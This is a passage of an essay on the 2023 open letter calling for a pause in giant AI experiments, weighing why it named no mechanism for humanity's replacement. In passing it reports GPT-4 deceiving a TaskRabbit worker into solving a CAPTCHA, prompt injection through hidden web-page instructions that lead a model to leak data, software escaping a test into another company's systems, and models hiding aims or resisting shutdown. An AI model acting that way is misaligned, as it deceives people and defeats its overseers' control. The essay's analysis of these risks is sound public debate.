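Struckman and Kupiec interviewed signatories who were not easily put off. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a researcher at Northeastern University, thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong. Another signatory hadn't read the whole letter. People like these would probably have signed a letter with an example or two in it. The students couldn't interview the people put off by the wording, because those people never signed.

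Two months later, another group also left out the mechanism and gave a reason. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed one sentence instead of a longer letter to draw a broader consensus.

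Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the statement on extinction risk, although they ran companies whose work the pause letter was meant to stop. "Extinction" is blunter than anything in the letter's question about nonhuman minds, so frightening language hadn't kept them from signing the letter. The letter also asked them to stop work, while the statement asked nothing of them. The comparison shows that people in the same field thought brevity would win signatures, but not that the letter's drafters reasoned the same way.

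### Leaving critics less to attack

The drafters shaped the text around objections they expected. Tegmark has said that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose a six-month pause to pre-empt the argument that China would catch up, and *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gives critics the same answer. Naming a mechanism would have raised many more objections. Yudkowsky's story about emailed DNA, for example, leaves readers arguing about protein laboratories.

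Tegmark also wanted to make the subject respectable. He told Albergotti that many people were anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of being seen as "Luddite scaremongers". His main goal was to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He told The Guardian that the letter had succeeded and made alarm about AI "socially acceptable". A detailed account of how machines might kill everyone would have worked against that goal.

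Drafters who wanted above all to avoid ridicule would hardly have written about nonhuman minds replacing us. Caution explains why the letter names no mechanism only if they thought a bare question sounded more sober than a story about how it would happen. It may well sound more sober, since each reader can imagine whichever mechanism seems least absurd.

Tegmark was less guarded under his own name. In a *Time* essay a month after the letter, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) argued that if superintelligence drives humanity extinct, the likely cause will be its competence, not malice or consciousness. Harrison Dupré, in *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"*, quotes him calling the threat "unaligned superintelligence". This suggests the sudden-takeover reading, or at least one involving misaligned AI. Tegmark is unlikely to have formed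 this view after the letter, since he had written about such scenarios in 2017. He probably thought it didn't belong in a letter for thousands of people to sign.

### What FLI said it did not know

Uncertainty is another possible reason the letter names no mechanism. In the FAQ, FLI assumes that AI able to match the best people at almost any task is possible and will arrive sooner than many expected, but adds, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." It also doubts that full consensus on all the difficult issues is possible.

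For readers who think such AI is hype, the Future of Life Institute gives three examples of harm from existing systems. In 2022, researchers showed that a model designed to find medicines could design new biochemical weapons. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could trick a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. A person died by suicide after a conversation with a chatbot.

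These cases involve misuse, deception and harm to a user, but in none of them does a machine replace anyone. The TaskRabbit case comes closest to "outsmart", but the model deceived the worker to get help with something it couldn't do itself, which is the opposite of making people obsolete. The examples, which were the ones available in March 2023, support a general fear of powerful and poorly understood systems.

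Uncertainty explains why the drafters wrote "might eventually" better than it explains why they never said how nonhuman minds would replace us. A year after the letter, Aguirre wrote that the engineers who build giant AI systems don't know what capabilities or risks the next generation will have, only that they will be greater. This is a sincere reason for not predicting a particular catastrophe, but people who are unsure can still list possibilities. Aguirre listed some in the same article, including terrorists with biological weapons and millions of people without work. The drafters also cited Bostrom and Carlsmith, so they knew of at least one mechanism in detail.

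### Making developers prove that AI is safe

The letter may not have needed a mechanism, because its rule about confidence puts the burden of proof on developers. Tegmark compared this with the US Food and Drug Administration, which doesn't let a company sell a medicine until the company has convinced experts that the medicine is safe and its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency doesn't have to work out in advance how the medicine might kill people.

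The Future of Life Institute has kept to this approach. Six months after the letter, it wanted governments to license AI systems only if their developers proved them safe, secure and ethical. In a podcast interview (Filan, 2025), Aguirre proposed rules that grow stricter as systems grow more powerful, with no requirements for lightweight or narrow ones. He would prohibit superintelligence until someone can offer something like a mathematical proof of its safety, which he said nobody can do now.

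The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then on leave from the University of Texas to work on safety at OpenAI, found the letter's reasoning incomplete. On 30 March 2023 he published a blog post called *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*. He asked the signatories whether their argument would also have stopped the printing press, radio or the internet, since nobody could foresee all their effects either. He also asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know it was safe to resume.

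He also put a dilemma to signatories who had dismissed language models as unimpressive, in effect asking them for a mechanism. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, a smarter successor should be safer, and a pause would delay it. If it was dangerous because it was becoming too smart, he wanted them to admit it.

The drafters can answer the printing press objection, because their rule calls for more confidence where the possible effects are larger. But judging how large the effects could be takes at least a rough account of how they would come about. There are several plausible accounts of how AI could take humanity's place, and nobody has one for printed books. Without those accounts, the rule would treat AI like any other new invention. Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) includes the reminder that imagining something terrible doesn't mean it will happen.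 That is true, and people need a mechanism to judge whether an imagined disaster is worth preparing for.

The answer to Aaronson's question about six months is weaker. Wanting to prevent an argument about China explains why the pause wasn't longer, but it has nothing to do with how long safety work would take. FLI accepts in the FAQ that the necessary measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". If the drafters had had a particular danger in mind, they could at least have estimated how long people would need to prepare for it.

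On when to resume, Aguirre's forum comment is clear that the pause should last until developers have affirmatively shown that the risk is gone. It is harder to say what would count as showing this. In medicine, a trial can reveal harms that nobody predicted, because each patient is a separate test. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, doctors can be about 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than:

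3 ÷ 3,000 = 1 in 1,000 patients

Developers can't test whether an AI system will replace humanity by running 3,000 trials, so they would need a different kind of evidence, based on an argument about how the system could fail and why it won't. Aguirre's mathematical proof would have the same difficulty, since a proof has to establish a definite statement. A proof that an AI system can't leave its computer would help prevent a takeover, but it wouldn't stop a company from using the system to replace its staff.

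The precedent FLI offers for a pause was also more specific about the danger. In the 1970s, scientists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and wrote safety rules at a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. When they proposed the halt in 1974, they named the kinds of experiment they feared, such as putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that lacked them. They couldn't be sure that anyone would fall ill, but they could say how it might happen. At Asilomar, this helped them match the precautions to the risk of each type of experiment, and most of the research resumed.

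### Critics who saw science fiction

Other critics thought the letter described the wrong dangers. On 29 March 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a response. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* contrasted the letter's fears with problems that already existed. The letter warned of a flood of propaganda, but Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that people who spread lies had never had a shortage of them, and worried more about people trusting a chatbot's accidental errors. They saw companies gaining power over the workers whose labour and creations had made the models possible, rather than the end of all jobs. Instead of distant catastrophes, they raised security flaws in products that connect a language model to someone's email or files.

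Each of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples comes with a mechanism that a reader can check. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and a model that reads the page may follow them and send out private data. The letter's question about nonhuman minds comes with no such mechanism, which made it easy to dismiss as science fiction. Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that a pause is part of an approach that suits nuclear weapons but fits AI badly, and that governments should instead regulate the products that companies build with AI.

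The critics' contrast between speculative and real risks looks less sharp after the break-in at Hugging Face. Software got out of a badly isolated test and into another company's systems, the sort of security failure the critics wanted people to take seriously. Developers also lost control of their AI for a time, which the letter had warned about. An account of how weak security could lead to loss of control could have appealed to both sides in 2023.

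The letter was also criticised by people it had cited. The first work in its notes is "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March, the four replied in a joint statement. They agreed with some of the letter's ideas, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering and hype about imagined "digital minds" had overshadowed these proposals. They wanted attention on the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

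Their complaint that the letter dealt with none of these harms goes too far. The first of the letter's four questions is about propaganda, and the drafters asked for liability and for systems to trace synthetic content. But they wrote nothing about stolen data or the people who label it. FLI replies in its FAQ that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive", and it lists discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among its concerns.

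Some signatories shared the critics' anger. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, complained to Struckman and Kupiec about the low pay and distressing work of content moderators in poorer countries. A takeover story would probably have driven signatories and critics further apart, but an account of how AI concentrates power might have brought them closer, because the critics had named that danger themselves. Since the letter gave no mechanism, critics could assume it meant a takeover, the mechanism they disliked most.

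### Losing to a stronger chess player

Defenders of the letter can reply that nobody should expect it to describe how a superior mind would win. A chess beginner playing a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves, since predicting them would take a grandmaster's skill.

Chess ratings put numbers on this. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as a half and a loss as 0, and the standard formula is:

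weaker player's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))

With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player should average about 0.09 points per game, and with a gap of 800, about 0.01. The formula uses no information about openings, tactics or the position on the board.

Chess ratings can predict who will win because they are based on thousands of earlier games. Humanity has no record of games against minds that far exceed it, so confidence about the result needs another basis. The chess player also knows that the opponent wants to win, that both sides know the rules, and what checkmate looks like, and doesn't know only the sequence of moves.

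Applied to AI, the argument shows that a warning about takeover needn't specify whether the machines would use hacking, bribery or a virus. It doesn't show that AI will attempt a takeover. That requires a reason to think the AI would have aims opposed to ours, which Bostrom and Carlsmith try to provide. The argument also doesn't help with gradual obsolescence or competitive displacement, where people may have no opponent at all, as when a worker loses a job to cheap software.

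Aguirre offered Filan a similar comparison that doesn't depend on hostility. Ten kindergartners bring in a corporate chief executive to help solve their problems. The executive may mean them no harm, but is so much more knowledgeable, worldly and persuasive that the children can't be in control. Aguirre thinks controlling a superintelligence may be impossible in the same way, though he says nobody knows.

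His comparison covers more of the letter, because it ends in loss of control without a fight. It still leaves open whether the children are neglected, robbed or very well cared for. Most children benefit from having an adult in charge, and in real life courts and other adults would also watch the executive. Loss of control follows fairly easily from a great difference in ability, while replacement needs further steps.

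Defenders can make a statistical point too, since an outcome is always at least as likely as any one route to it. If three independent routes to disaster each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent

A person could therefore be much more worried about replacement than about any particular way it might happen. But the 14 percent estimate depends on all three routes. If a critic showed that two of them were impossible, the estimate should fall to 5 percent, and a person who had never listed the routes would not know to lower it.

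### Different dangers need different safeguards

Even if people can foresee a defeat without knowing how it will happen, they need some idea of how in order to prevent it. Theatres need exits in case of fire and barriers in case of flood, and an inspector who knew only that something terrible might happen wouldn't know which to order.

The signatories who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec illustrate this. They had all signed the same call for a pause, and they wanted quite different rules:

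| Signatory | Dangers he stressed | What he wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Rosman | Criminals and others who misuse AI | Less public access to the largest models |
| Andrew Barto, a pioneer of machine learning | Propaganda, and systems that pursue the wrong goal | Strong rules for industry that leave research alone |
| Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive | Lost jobs, and models that influence people's opinions | Scrutiny of data and training methods, while companies carry on |
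| James Koppel | Human extinction | No systems more powerful than GPT-4 |

The letter's pause is close to what Koppel wanted, because he thought even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity was too high. The pause wouldn't have done much about Rosman's fears, since criminals could already use GPT-4, and Perilli told the students that he didn't want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. None of the other three would have needed Koppel's argument, and it's unclear from the letter whether the drafters relied on it.

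The safety protocols that the letter proposes have the same problem. Outside experts were to audit them, but auditors have to know which danger to check for. They could guard against a takeover by testing whether a model hides its aims or resists being switched off, but guarding against competitive displacement would mean checking whether the companies that use the model can still overrule it. The protocols cover only "design and development", so a developer could follow them perfectly while its customers handed one decision after another to the model.

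One reply is that some precautions work even when no one knows the mechanism of harm. Mediterranean ports began isolating arriving travellers in the fourteenth century, long before anyone knew what caused plague, and this probably saved lives. A pause on AI would likewise give people time to address many dangers. The reply is fair, but the ports would have done better if they had also known about rats and fleas. A pause would also help only if people used it to study the dangers.

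Aguirre's work on forecasting suggests another drawback of naming no mechanism. He helped found Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and told Filan that he had learned more from writing the questions than from the answers. He said it rarely matters whether an event is 70 or 80 percent likely, but it is very valuable to define the event so carefully that everybody agrees on what it is. The letter's question about nonhuman minds is too vague to go on Metaculus, but people there could forecast how much of an AI company's research runs without human direction. The answer would show whether one route to replacement was becoming possible.

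The letter probably wouldn't have brought about a pause even if it had named a mechanism. Yudkowsky described one in *Time* on 29 March 2023 and asked for much more than the letter did, and no laboratory stopped for him either. The companies were competing with one another, and Tegmark never expected them to stop at once. He judged the letter by whether people felt free to discuss the danger, and by that measure it did better than he had hoped.

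### What FLI left out in 2023 and wrote later

FLI and its leaders have since said more about how people might lose their place. Aguirre told Filan that he worried about power ending up with a few companies, with a government that uses AI for surveillance, or with AI itself. In the last case, he described people "deferring decisions to a network of AI systems" until they had largely lost their ability to act for themselves, which wouldn't necessarily require one AI to take over everything. Competitive displacement would end in a similar way.

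His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* is also more definite about the result. The Future of Life Institute introduced a podcast about it with the claim that unchecked development of autonomous AI smarter than people will "almost inevitably lead to human replacement". The 2023 letter said only that nonhuman minds "might eventually" replace us. The essay also proposes building AI as a tool for people instead of as an autonomous general intelligence.

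The Statement on Superintelligence, from later in 2025, returns to the letter's approach. Its introduction names more outcomes than the letter's question does, including economic obsolescence, disempowerment, loss of control and extinction, but it still doesn't explain how any of them would happen. Its conditions for lifting the ban on superintelligence again put the burden of proof on developers.

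These texts also support the coalition explanation. Tegmark and Aguirre describe causes when they write or speak for themselves, but FLI mostly lists outcomes when it wants tens of thousands of people to sign. This pattern isn't proof, because a short public statement has little room for explanation whatever its purpose.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 partly breaks the pattern by beginning to describe a mechanism, one that a broad coalition agreed to. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies' race to deploy AI and replace people would concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions". Unlike in the letter, power goes to institutions, which people may still run, rather than to nonhuman minds. A coalition may find it easier to agree on a mechanism involving familiar things such as companies, jobs and power than on one that depends on what a machine would want.

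A more recent letter from inside the industry also describes a process. It opens by saying that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that 1,224 employees of the leading laboratories signed it in 2026 and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The drafters of the 2023 letter had much less evidence, since automated research was then mostly a forecast. The employees also asked for less: they wanted the ability to slow down, whereas the drafters wanted companies to stop at once. The employees' letter therefore shows that naming a mechanism needn't put off signatories or companies, but not that it would have won the drafters more support in 2023.
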